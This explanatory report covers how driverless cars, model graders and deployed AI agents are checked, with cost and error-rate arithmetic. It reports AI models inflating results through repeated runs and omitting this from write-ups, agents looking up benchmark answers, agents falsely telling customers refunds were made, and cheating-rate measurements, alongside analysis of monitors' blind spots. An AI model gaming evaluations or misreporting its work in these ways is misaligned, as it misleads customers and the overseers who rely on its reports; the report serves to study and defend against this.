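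An earlier repair raised similar doubts. Some Waymo cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair a year later because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after that date. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since police can't see every violation and schools close for the summer.

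### Simulation and staged expansion

Simulation lets engineers test every new version in the same dangerous situations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Human driving results in one death per 92 million miles, so 100 reconstructed fatal crashes represent the deadliest moments of about 9 billion miles of driving.

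However, these crashes show only how people fail. A driver who sees a row of cones seldom drives between them at speed, so a library of human crashes would contain few examples of Waymo's freeway problem. Once engineers know about such cases, they can add them to the library and test each later version on them at almost no extra cost.

Test miles on real roads can also be more informative than ordinary driving. By the zero-failure rule, driving through 300 different construction zones without an error would show an error rate below 1%. If a car normally meets one such zone every 1,000 miles, this would take 300,000 miles of ordinary driving. A specialist who drove straight from one zone to the next, with the zones ten miles apart, could do it in 3,000 miles. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California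 DMV Restriction* (2026).

Staged expansion limits the damage while a company collects this evidence. Suppose a new version makes a serious lane error once every 100,000 miles. If the whole fleet used it, it would make about 40 such errors in the first week. If only 5% of the cars used it, it would make about two, which might be enough to stop the rollout. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). When it paused freeway trips, it could keep running on city streets, where its earlier evidence still applied. Staging works less well for deaths, because a small group of cars would have to drive for decades to show a difference.

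### Remote staff

Once cars are in service, *remote assistance* staff do some of the monitoring. At Waymo, the software sends a request to whoever is free when it meets an ambiguous situation, and staff don't watch the cars continuously. They usually respond within seconds, and may check whether a passenger has left something in the car or suggest a way round an obstacle. The software keeps control of the car and can reject the suggestion. A more experienced team deals with collisions, police and towing (Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, 2026).

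Waymo said that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the fleet's 4 million miles a week amount to 200,000 hours of driving. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 staff hours a week. The table compares this staffing level with an assumed ratio of one person for every ten cars, at $30 an hour in both cases.

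| | One per 43 cars | One per 10 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on duty | 70 | 300 |
| Labour per driven hour | 3.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cost per driven hour | $1.76 | $7.56 |

A human driver would cost $30 per driven hour, so even the higher staffing level, one remote worker per ten cars, saves three-quarters of that labour. Staff must also be available while cars are parked or charging, so this level takes 15 minutes of staff time per driven hour instead of six. Moving from one per ten to one per 43 saves $5.80 an hour, but cutting remote staff further could save at most another $1.76. Waymo would therefore gain little from accepting much more risk to go below one per 43.

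Outsiders can't easily tell how the ratio of cars to remote staff has changed. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen considerably, but keeps the details confidential. If it still had 70 people on duty when its fleet reached 4,488 cars in November, each would have covered about 64 cars. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to say how often remote staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a company has fewer staff per car because its cars need less help or because requests wait longer.

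A system that relies on cars to request help can also miss mistakes that the software doesn't detect. For example, a car that doesn't recognize a construction zone may not request help. Waymo's June update made more remote help available after a car had entered such a zone, but the company still needs other ways to find undetected mistakes, such as reviewing recorded drives and complaints.

Remote staff can make mistakes too. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up children, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators. The car's software can reject bad advice, but Markey's office says it relied on incorrect information from a remote worker.

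Average staffing is also a poor guide to the worst hour. If a storm made 5% of Waymo's 3,000 cars ask for help at once, 70 people would face 150 requests. Cars can pull over while they wait, but a stopped car may block traffic. Zoox, a competitor, told Markey in a letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of cars available to passengers.

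## Grading AI output with other AI models

Waymo can learn from a crash that one of its cars may have made a mistake, but no such event follows a wrong figure in a market report. Anyone who wants to know how often a language model gets figures wrong therefore has to test it on purpose. Researchers give the model a set of tasks and mark the results. This is called an *evaluation*, or a *benchmark* if the tasks are fixed so that researchers can give different models the same test. Researchers increasingly use *model graders*, language models that judge the output of other models, to do the marking.

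### What an evaluation consists of

Each task needs a prompt, any files or software it refers to, and a way to score the result. If the task is to make a spreadsheet table, a program can compare the table with a *reference answer*. A report on heat pumps has no single correct version, so the grader gets a *rubric* instead, which lists what a good report must contain. Many evaluations also have a *human baseline*, which shows how well or how quickly people do the same tasks.

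*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three benchmarks of digital work. In APEX-Agents, a model grades AI work on 480 banking, consulting and legal tasks against rubrics. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, human experts compare the AI's work with a person's. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, that took an average of 29 hours each. Clients had paid about $600 per project, but freelancers supplied their old work to the benchmark for an average of $41. At those prices, the human work for all 240 projects cost about $10,000 instead of $144,000.

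Human baselines are harder to replace with cheaper substitutes. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the human working time for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) uses about 230 tasks, with measured human times for some and estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%. Cost also influences which tasks METR includes. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's explanation that very few of its tasks penalize single mistakes, partly because human baselines for such tasks would be more expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) offers a cheaper method that estimates human times for new tasks from model performance, but it still needs some measured human times to set the scale.

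### Where the money goes

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry that builds tasks for training and testing AI. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Copies of websites for agents to practise on cost about $20,000 each, and a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost $300,000. One founder found it easier to hire experts than to check their work. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), auditors spent just over 1,100 hours on the tasks, answers and rubrics, which would cost about $110,000 at $100 an hour. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) paid 38 experts $48,700 to label and clean its data.

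Running an evaluation can be cheap compared with building it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. At that rate, running a 200-task evaluation once would cost about $370, while building it at $1,000 per task would cost $200,000.

Long tasks cost much more to run. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a software benchmark can cost over $2,200. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and its work is graded against 8,316 criteria. Running OpenAI's older model o1 on all 20 papers costs about $8,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Grading the results with the smaller o3-mini adds $1,320, but grading them with o1 would cost about $16,600. Verification would then cost about twice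 as much as production, even with no people involved.

Agents also need repeated tests because they are inconsistent. The same article describes a customer service benchmark on which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent had to succeed on all eight of eight runs. Repeating all of Kapoor and colleagues' tests eight times would cost about $320,000. Without repeats, many comparisons between agents are unreliable. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) looked at agents that seemed to offer the best accuracy for their price, and found that 27 of the 35 steps from one agent to the next could be due to chance. One run's published cost was also wrong, listed as $489 when it should have been about $42.

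### Which parts have become cheaper

Kapoor and colleagues used software to cut the time needed to set up a benchmark from as much as a week to hours. For simple question-and-answer benchmarks, researchers can often rank models almost as well with 100 to 200 times less computing, because a few questions account for most of the differences between models. For agents, the best comparable reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* saves more computing by predicting how an attempt will end and stopping it early.

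The price of a given level of performance is also falling, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year according to Cottier (2025) in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. But evaluators usually want to test the newest models, which often do better the more computing they use. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that tests with modest computing limits understate what agents can do. Cottier expected thorough testing of the best models to cost millions of dollars a year.

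Routine labels have become very cheap. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworkers labelled each example, at a total cost of £0.41 per example. Using a model would cost between a quarter of a cent and 36 cents per example, depending on the model.

Experts' hours haven't become cheaper, but projects can use fewer of them. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) used human checkers only for cases that automatic checks couldn't settle, which still took 455 hours. The project spent about $2,500 on paid checkers and $3,200 on models, but the $2,500 understates the value of the human work because some of the checkers were volunteers.

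### How a model grader works

Suppose the consultancy wants a model to grade its heat pump reports. An analyst writes a rubric with criteria such as "explains who can get the subsidy". The grader's prompt contains the report, one or more criteria, and an explanation of the possible marks. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, uses "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied". The grader returns a mark for each criterion, and a program adds them up. If a partially satisfied criterion earns half a point, a report that satisfies 14 of 20 criteria, partially satisfies four and fails two scores 16 out of 20.

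The last step is to compare the marks with human ones. For *DRBench Pro*, ten annotators with PhD-level training labelled 3,695 report-criterion pairs. Two people marked each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two's agreement was 0.841 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would have produced 40% agreement, the two gave the same mark about 90% of the time.

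The pairs came from only 12 reports. If each mark took a minute, the first two annotators would have spent about ten hours on every report. The model grader cost an average of 27 cents per report.

Human grades aren't always a reliable standard. University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a test in which experts checked claims from research reports in their own fields. They were right on only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. When an AI grader disagrees with a single expert, the expert may be wrong.

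Models still seem to be worse than people at grading arguments that need judgement. In a METR test from November 2026, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Automatic tests have a related weakness, since agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

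### Known biases

When a grader chooses between two answers, its choice can depend on which answer comes first, which is longer and whether a related model wrote one of them. An evaluator can test for order bias by swapping the answers and running the grader again. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a way to correct such biases after the grader has chosen. Suppose a grader prefers the longer answer in 100 cases, with 80% confidence each time, but is right in only 65. The method lowers the grader's stated confidence for that group and makes similar corrections for other groups where confidence and accuracy differ.

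The examples in a grader's prompt can also have a large effect on the results. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a grader had to accept or reject answers after seeing a few examples marked as accepted or rejected. When most of the examples were accepted answers, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, although the answers being graded hadn't changed. Examples that were mostly rejections had no comparable effect, so this bias can raise a model's measured accuracy but not lower it. It takes little effort to use equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples and average the results over at least four different sets. Balanced examples remove the inflation, but the grader can still be wrong about individual answers.

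### When two graders make the same mistake

An obvious way to catch more errors is to add a second grader. Suppose each grader misses 20% of errors, and a person looks at any report that either of them flags. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second grader adds nothing and they still miss 20%. In general, the share that both miss is

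m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is the share that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation between misses | Errors missed by both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 120 |
| 1 | 200 |

The second grader also adds false alarms. If each grader wrongly flags 5% of good reports, two independent graders will together send almost 10% of them to a person.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The overlap is greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Replacing two mediocre graders with two excellent ones will usually reduce the number of errors they miss, but the two may be more likely to miss the same ones.

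*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of grader, and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even with more computing and instructions to avoid a suspected cause. Passing some cases from the cheap grader to a more expensive one therefore helped only a little. Some of the apparent errors may come from disagreement among the human raters or from conventions missing from the rubric, and the study can't separate these from blind spots that the models share.

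Catalini, Hui and Wu worry that AI graders may miss the same errors. A company can measure this overlap for its own graders by testing two of them on a sample of outputs with known errors, then counting how many errors each one misses and how many both miss. Choosing graders from different developers is a sensible start, but it doesn't guarantee that their mistakes are independent.

### Correcting the failure rate

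A grader can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, provided somebody knows how many. Suppose it flags 10% of reports, catches 80% of bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If r is the true share of bad reports, then

0.10 = 0.80r + 0.05(1 − r), so r = (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 6.7%

Out of 1,000 reports, about 67 are bad. The grader flags 100 reports, of which 53 are bad and 47 are good. It misses the other 13 or so bad reports.

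The estimate of the true failure rate is sensitive to how often the grader flags good reports. If it wrongly flagged 3% of them instead of 5%, the true failure rate would be 9.1%, and if it wrongly flagged 8%, the rate would be 2.8%. People therefore have to label enough reports to measure the grader's mistakes, and repeat the measurement when the reports change.

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2023, takes the average machine grade for all the outputs and adds the average of the human grade minus the machine grade in a labelled sample. This avoids estimating the two error rates separately. Suppose an AI grader marks 10,000 reports and flags 10% as bad. Analysts check a random 600 and find 40 bad reports, while the grader flagged 60 of them. The correction is (40 − 60)/600, or −3.3 percentage points, and the estimated failure rate is again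 6.7%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average, however biased the grader is. For this to hold, the labelled reports must be a random sample of the kind of reports the machine graded, and the human labels must be correct. The grader must also stay the same, which users can't always ensure. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without telling its users.

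The paper's formula for the estimate's uncertainty lets us calculate how many labels the method saves. The next table shows roughly how many reports people must check to estimate a true failure rate of 6.7% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, if a machine grades 10,000 reports.

| Method | Reports people must check |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 600 |
| Grader catches 80% of bad reports, wrongly flags 5% of good ones | 620 |
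| Same grader, but its grades get half weight | 370 |
| Grader catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 130 |

The first grader saves no checks at full weight. It disagrees with the analysts on 6% of reports, almost the share that are bad, so correcting its mistakes takes as many checks as counting bad reports directly. Giving its grades less weight helps, and a later version of the method, PPI++, chooses the weight from the data. The grader also saves more checks when bad reports are common. If half of the reports were bad, it would reduce the number of checks from about 2,400 to 1,500 even at full weight.

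With the better grader, the consultancy would spend $3,900 on human checks at $30 each, instead of $18,000. Grading 10,000 reports at 27 cents each would add $2,700. But the method estimates only the overall failure rate, so it can show whether a new model is better than the old one, not which reports the grader wrongly passed.

### Why a producer's own report is not enough

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether AI could invent a useful training method. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The test compared their work with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

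Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method made training much slower. Adjusting for that and excluding work outside the task's rules lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

The models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Both models acknowledged in their working notes that these repeats would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

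Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, which makes them hard to grade. A model grader could check every sentence, find them all accurate and still miss that the method didn't work. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. A grader would need at least the logs and a list of every run, including the unsuccessful ones.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that its AI reviewer can't be trusted on its own to judge AI-written research, and finds more failures when reviewers also see the files behind a paper. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Checking only whether an answer is correct can also miss how an agent got it. When Kapoor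 and colleagues had a model search their agents' logs, they found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks. Checking logs costs more than checking answers, but models can do much of the reading.

Evaluations also need updating because models learn the answers, and the Epoch test was soon out of date. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably learned about the human method in training, got the highest score by building on that method without attribution. To test whether such a model can invent something, Epoch will need a paper that wasn't in the model's training data.

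### Whether graders will keep up

Some AI graders are improving very quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on government policies and couldn't afford to have experts check them, so in *Verifying the Verifiers* they built a benchmark to test how well models find errors in such papers. The best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025, about 83% by February 2026, and 99% in July. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. On an older benchmark, reported in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, no model found more than about 21% of 91 serious errors in 83 published papers, which suggests a similarly low starting point.

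These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the cost of checking hardly falls as computing gets cheaper. But the 99% figure is for papers with a single known error. Graders found a smaller share of the errors when a paper had several, and their confidence scores were too unreliable for deciding which papers could skip human review. The benchmark covers only the kinds of error on Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's list, and a paper with none of them can still be about a pointless question.

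False alarms could become a bigger problem than missed errors as producers improve. Suppose a grader catches 99% of bad reports and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 20% of reports are bad, 83% of its flags are right. If only 2% are bad, 29% of its flags are right, and people have to reject more than two false alarms for every real error it catches. To keep 83% of its flags right as reports improve, the grader would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.4%.

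Models also improve more slowly on tasks where nobody can quickly confirm the answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Developers can train a model on thousands of arithmetic problems with known answers, but only experienced people can judge whether an evaluation measures something important, and they may disagree.

The view that graders will keep up with producers therefore seems right for calculations, sources and well-understood research errors, but doubtful for judgement. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on Epoch's regular work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its own staff. The best models scored 65%, and grading their work took more effort than most standard benchmarks require.

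## Supervising AI agents after deployment

An evaluation tests an AI agent on tasks someone chose in advance. After launch, customers choose the tasks, and some will write prompts that no tester thought of.

Suppose the online shop that lets customers pay in instalments launches an agent in January to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the shop's rules allow a refund and tells the payment system to send the money. It has a million conversations in its first year. If a person needs ten minutes to check each conversation, at a cost of $5, checking them all would cost $5 million.

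### What the logs contain

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record an AI system generates in use. For the refund agent, this includes the customer's messages, the agent's replies and any reasoning it wrote down, each command it sent to the payment system, and each response it received. The log should also contain the time, any error codes and the model version.

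The shop needs the payment system's responses because the agent's own messages can be wrong. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has refunded $686 when the database has no record of it. Advani calls this "false success" and looked for it in 9,876 simulated customer service conversations. In the retail tasks, agents failed in 895 of 4,029 conversations, and 47% of those failures were false successes. This means that in about one retail conversation in ten, the agent wrongly told the customer that the problem was solved. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

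Language models were poor at detecting from the transcript when an agent had falsely claimed success. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none of the five graders scored above 0.65, even when Advani gave them the full specification of the task. They tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple program that had learned which words and phrases go with false success scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. For the same amount of human review, such programs found four to eight times as many false successes as the best grader. The graders were older models, so the gap may have narrowed.

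The shop can do better still by using its payment records. A program can compare every refund the agent promises with the money that left the account, at almost no cost. The comparison won't show whether the customer was entitled to the refund, so a person or a program still has to read conversations.

### Searching and summarising transcripts

One agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. Refund conversations are much shorter, but there are a million of them. Two widely used kinds of tool help people search such collections.

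AISI built Inspect Scout with the company Meridian Labs as an addition to Inspect, its evaluation platform. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the tool's basic unit, the *scanner*, which turns part of a transcript into a simple result. A scanner can search for a phrase or use a language model to answer a question, such as "Did the agent refund an order that was outside the return period?"

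The wording of a transcript search affects what it finds. To measure how often agents had refused cybersecurity tasks, Dubois and colleagues first searched for words like "sorry" and "dangerous". This missed refusals phrased differently, so they asked a model to sort each transcript into one of four categories. The model agreed with human labels on 99% of 400 examples. But while reading those examples, the researchers found agents that had given up and blamed a faulty test environment, and they had to widen their definition of a refusal. They also recommend making a scanner cite the relevant lines, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

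Docent, made by the research organization Transluce, is better suited to finding problems that nobody has named yet. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that an analysis can begin with a database query, such as one for 100 conversations in which the customer wrote again within a week. Docent then makes one model call for each transcript, asking what went wrong. A final call groups all 100 answers by cause. If the largest group involves customers who returned only part of an order, the shop can write a question about partial returns and run it on every conversation.

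The summary can cite the 100 answers but not the conversations behind them, because each step can cite only the material it received directly. Before changing its refund rules, the shop should therefore open some of those conversations and check that the agent got partial returns wrong.

### Random samples and flagged conversations

The shop can use flagged conversations to find what to fix today, but not to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, because the flags depend on what the scanner looks for. If staff read 1,000 flagged conversations and find mistakes in 720, the 72% is the error rate for flagged conversations, not for all the agent's conversations. A rise in flags may also mean only that somebody changed the scanner.

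The shop can use a random sample to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, and can compare one month's sample with the next. But random sampling wastes effort on routine cases, so Dubois and colleagues advise sampling rare but important categories at a higher rate. Suppose 5% of conversations in January involve refunds over $500. The shop reads 100 of these and 100 of the rest, and finds six mistakes in the first group and one in the second. The raw error rate of 3.5% is too high because large refunds make up half the sample but only 5% of all conversations. Weighting each group by its share of conversations gives the correct estimate, 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.25%.

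### Checking in three stages

The shop can combine cheap and expensive checks to cover every conversation without having people read them all. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives the cost of using one model to monitor another as the number of tokens the monitor reads times the price per token read, plus the number it writes times the price per token written. It also notes that prices differ roughly tenfold between cheap and expensive models.

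Suppose a refund conversation has 2,000 tokens and a small model costs 25 cents per million tokens read. Checking a million conversations once costs $500. If the small model flags 2% of them, a stronger model can examine each of those 20,000 and write an explanation for two cents, or $400 in total. The stronger model passes the 1,000 most worrying conversations to people, who read them for a total of $5,000.

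Suppose 1,000 of the million conversations contain a serious mistake. The cheap check catches 80% of these, the stronger model catches 90% of those it receives, and the human readers catch 95% of those that reach them.

| Stage | Conversations checked | Cost | Serious mistakes caught so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check | 1,000,000 | $500 | 800 |
| Stronger model | 20,000 | $400 | 720 |
| People | 1,000 | $5,000 | 684 |

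The shop spends $5,900 and finds 684 of the 1,000 serious mistakes, or 68.4% (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95). Each stage looks fairly reliable, but together they miss almost a third. If people read everything, they would find 950. The additional 266 would cost about $18,800 each, so full reading makes sense only if a missed mistake costs more than that.

The first check is the best one to improve, because the mistakes it misses never reach the later stages. Raising its catch rate from 80% to 90% would catch about 85 more mistakes, while making the human readers perfect would catch only 36 more.

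Multiplying the catch rates could also give too low a figure if the shop tested each stage separately on the same set of mistakes, because the mistakes the cheap check misses may be ones the other stages would have missed anyway. If the stages' misses overlapped completely, the three together would catch 80%. Shared blind spots reduce the benefit of two graders working side by side, but they do less harm in a chain where every stage has to flag a conversation.

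The invented prices are somewhat low. *AutoRAS* (2026) tested four models as monitors on 100 agent runs, and checking all 100 cost between $0.17 and $4.89, depending on the model. At those rates, the two automatic stages would cost about $2,700 instead of $900, and human reading would still be the largest expense. The cheapest model agreed with human labels 96.2% of the time, and the most expensive, at 29 times the price, agreed 96.4% of the time. These percentages may overstate how well all four models detect failures. Each run had nine labels, and if only 50 of the 900 marked a failure, a monitor that never flagged anything would have agreed with 94.4% of them.

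The price also depends on when the monitor runs. If a conversation has 20 messages of 100 tokens each and the monitor rereads everything after each message, it reads 21,000 tokens instead of the 2,000 it would read in a single pass at the end, and the cheap check costs $5,250. A single check just before the agent sends money would stop most costly mistakes for much less.

### The conversations that nobody flagged

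In the example, 200 serious mistakes remain among the 980,000 conversations that the cheap check didn't flag. A random sample of 1,000 of these conversations has less than a one-in-five chance of including any of the mistakes. If it contains none, the zero-failure rule used for driverless cars shows only that the unflagged conversations probably contain fewer than about 2,900 serious mistakes.

The $5,000 sample also protects the shop against failures it hasn't anticipated. Suppose a delivery company changes its tracking codes, and the agent starts to refuse valid claims in 1% of conversations. The refusals are polite and nothing in the transcripts triggers the cheap check, so the number of flags doesn't change. A random sample of 1,000 conversations should still include about ten of the wrongly refused customers.

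To estimate how often rarer mistakes occur, the shop can have the stronger model check 50,000 random unflagged conversations for $1,000. If the model catches 90% of mistakes and raises false alarms at the same rate as before, people would have to read about 740 conversations, for another $3,700. They would find about nine serious mistakes, whereas spending the same $4,700 on having people read a random sample would usually find none. Having people read some conversations that no model has selected is still worthwhile, in case both models overlook the same problem.

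AISI used a model to count how often other models cheated in its tests. To estimate how much cheating this monitor missed, AISI tried it on cases that people had already found. The monitor might still miss some kinds of cheating, so AISI treats its results as lower bounds.

### How people's supervision changes with experience

At first the shop's staff approve every refund before the agent sends it. After a few thousand approvals, they will want to stop. Data on programmers show something similar.

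Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Users also interrupt the agent more as they gain experience, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

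Anthropic suggests that experienced users still supervise agents, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who approves each action can reject a bad one without interrupting. Fewer approvals would therefore lead to more interruptions even if users were no more attentive. Interruptions also don't always correct mistakes. About a third supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

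Part of the difference may also come from who is left after 750 sessions. People who had bad experiences may have stopped using the agent, so the remaining users may have been more trusting from the start and changed their habits little.

Better evidence for earned trust comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models improved over those months, and Claude itself judged whether a task had succeeded.

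Anthropic also found that among customers who build their own agents on its models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Ideally, complex tasks would get more supervision, because mistakes in them are usually harder to spot. Both figures are upper limits, since the classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Some of the reduction is a sensible use of time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result, and finds that they aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. If a session contains 200 actions and each approval takes ten seconds, approving them all takes 33 minutes. Anthropic classed 0.8% of its customers' agents' actions as irreversible. At that rate, a user who approved only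 the irreversible actions would have one or two to check.

Less checking can reflect earned trust, at least in programming, where tests soon reveal many mistakes. Anthropic warns that the shift may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Its figures don't show how many errors experienced users miss, so we can't tell from them whether these users check less because of earned trust or inattention.

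The shop can measure this for its own staff by slipping 50 old conversations with known mistakes into the pile they read each month. If they catch 47 in February and 30 in August, they are no longer reading carefully, perhaps because of automation bias, and the 95% catch rate in the example no longer holds.

### How the choice of model changes the bill

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

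Suppose the shop judges its agent by the number of refund cases it closes. In 10,000 conversations a year, the agent could close the case without solving the customer's problem. Each time it does so unnoticed, the shop loses $50. Human reviewers can read these conversations for $5 each and catch 80% of the cheating. The table assumes, for illustration, that Gray Swan's rates apply to these conversations.

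| Model | Cheating rate | Yearly cost if nobody reads them | Yearly cost if people read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $4,000 | $50,800 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | $20,500 | $54,100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | $70,500 | $64,100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $314,000 | $112,800 |

Reading the conversations saves money when the cheating rate is above 5/(0.8 × 50), or 12.5%. With either of the first two models, the shop saves money by relying on its ordinary checks for these conversations. With the other two, it should read them all, though it will still lose more than it would with a model that cheats less. Moving from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would save $43,600 over the year's million conversations, enough to justify paying about four cents more for each one.

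The real rates for refunds could be very different, because Gray Swan designed its scenarios to reveal cheating. The measured rates are also imprecise. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which would put the cost in the table between $6,000 and $39,000. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers. A shop could use the tracker to choose two or three candidates and then test them on its own refund cases.

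### Turning incidents into tests

In March the agent refunds the same order twice because a customer opened two chats at once. The shop fixes the fault and saves the case as a test, with an invented customer and a copy of the payment system that moves no money. The agent passes if it sends exactly one refund.

By December the shop might have 50 such tests. Because agents are inconsistent, it would run each test ten times. At five cents a run, this would cost $25, so the shop can repeat the tests after every change to the model, the agent's instructions or the payment system.

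The shop can also test the monitor on old incidents, as AISI did with known cases of cheating. AISI's work shows that such tests help measure a monitor, but not how many repeat incidents they prevent. A fix may not prevent a repeat, as Waymo found when its cars drove into closed freeway lanes again a few months after an update meant to stop this. The shop should therefore vary each test, for example by having the customer open three chats or write once by email and once by chat.

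### Widening permissions and keeping actions reversible

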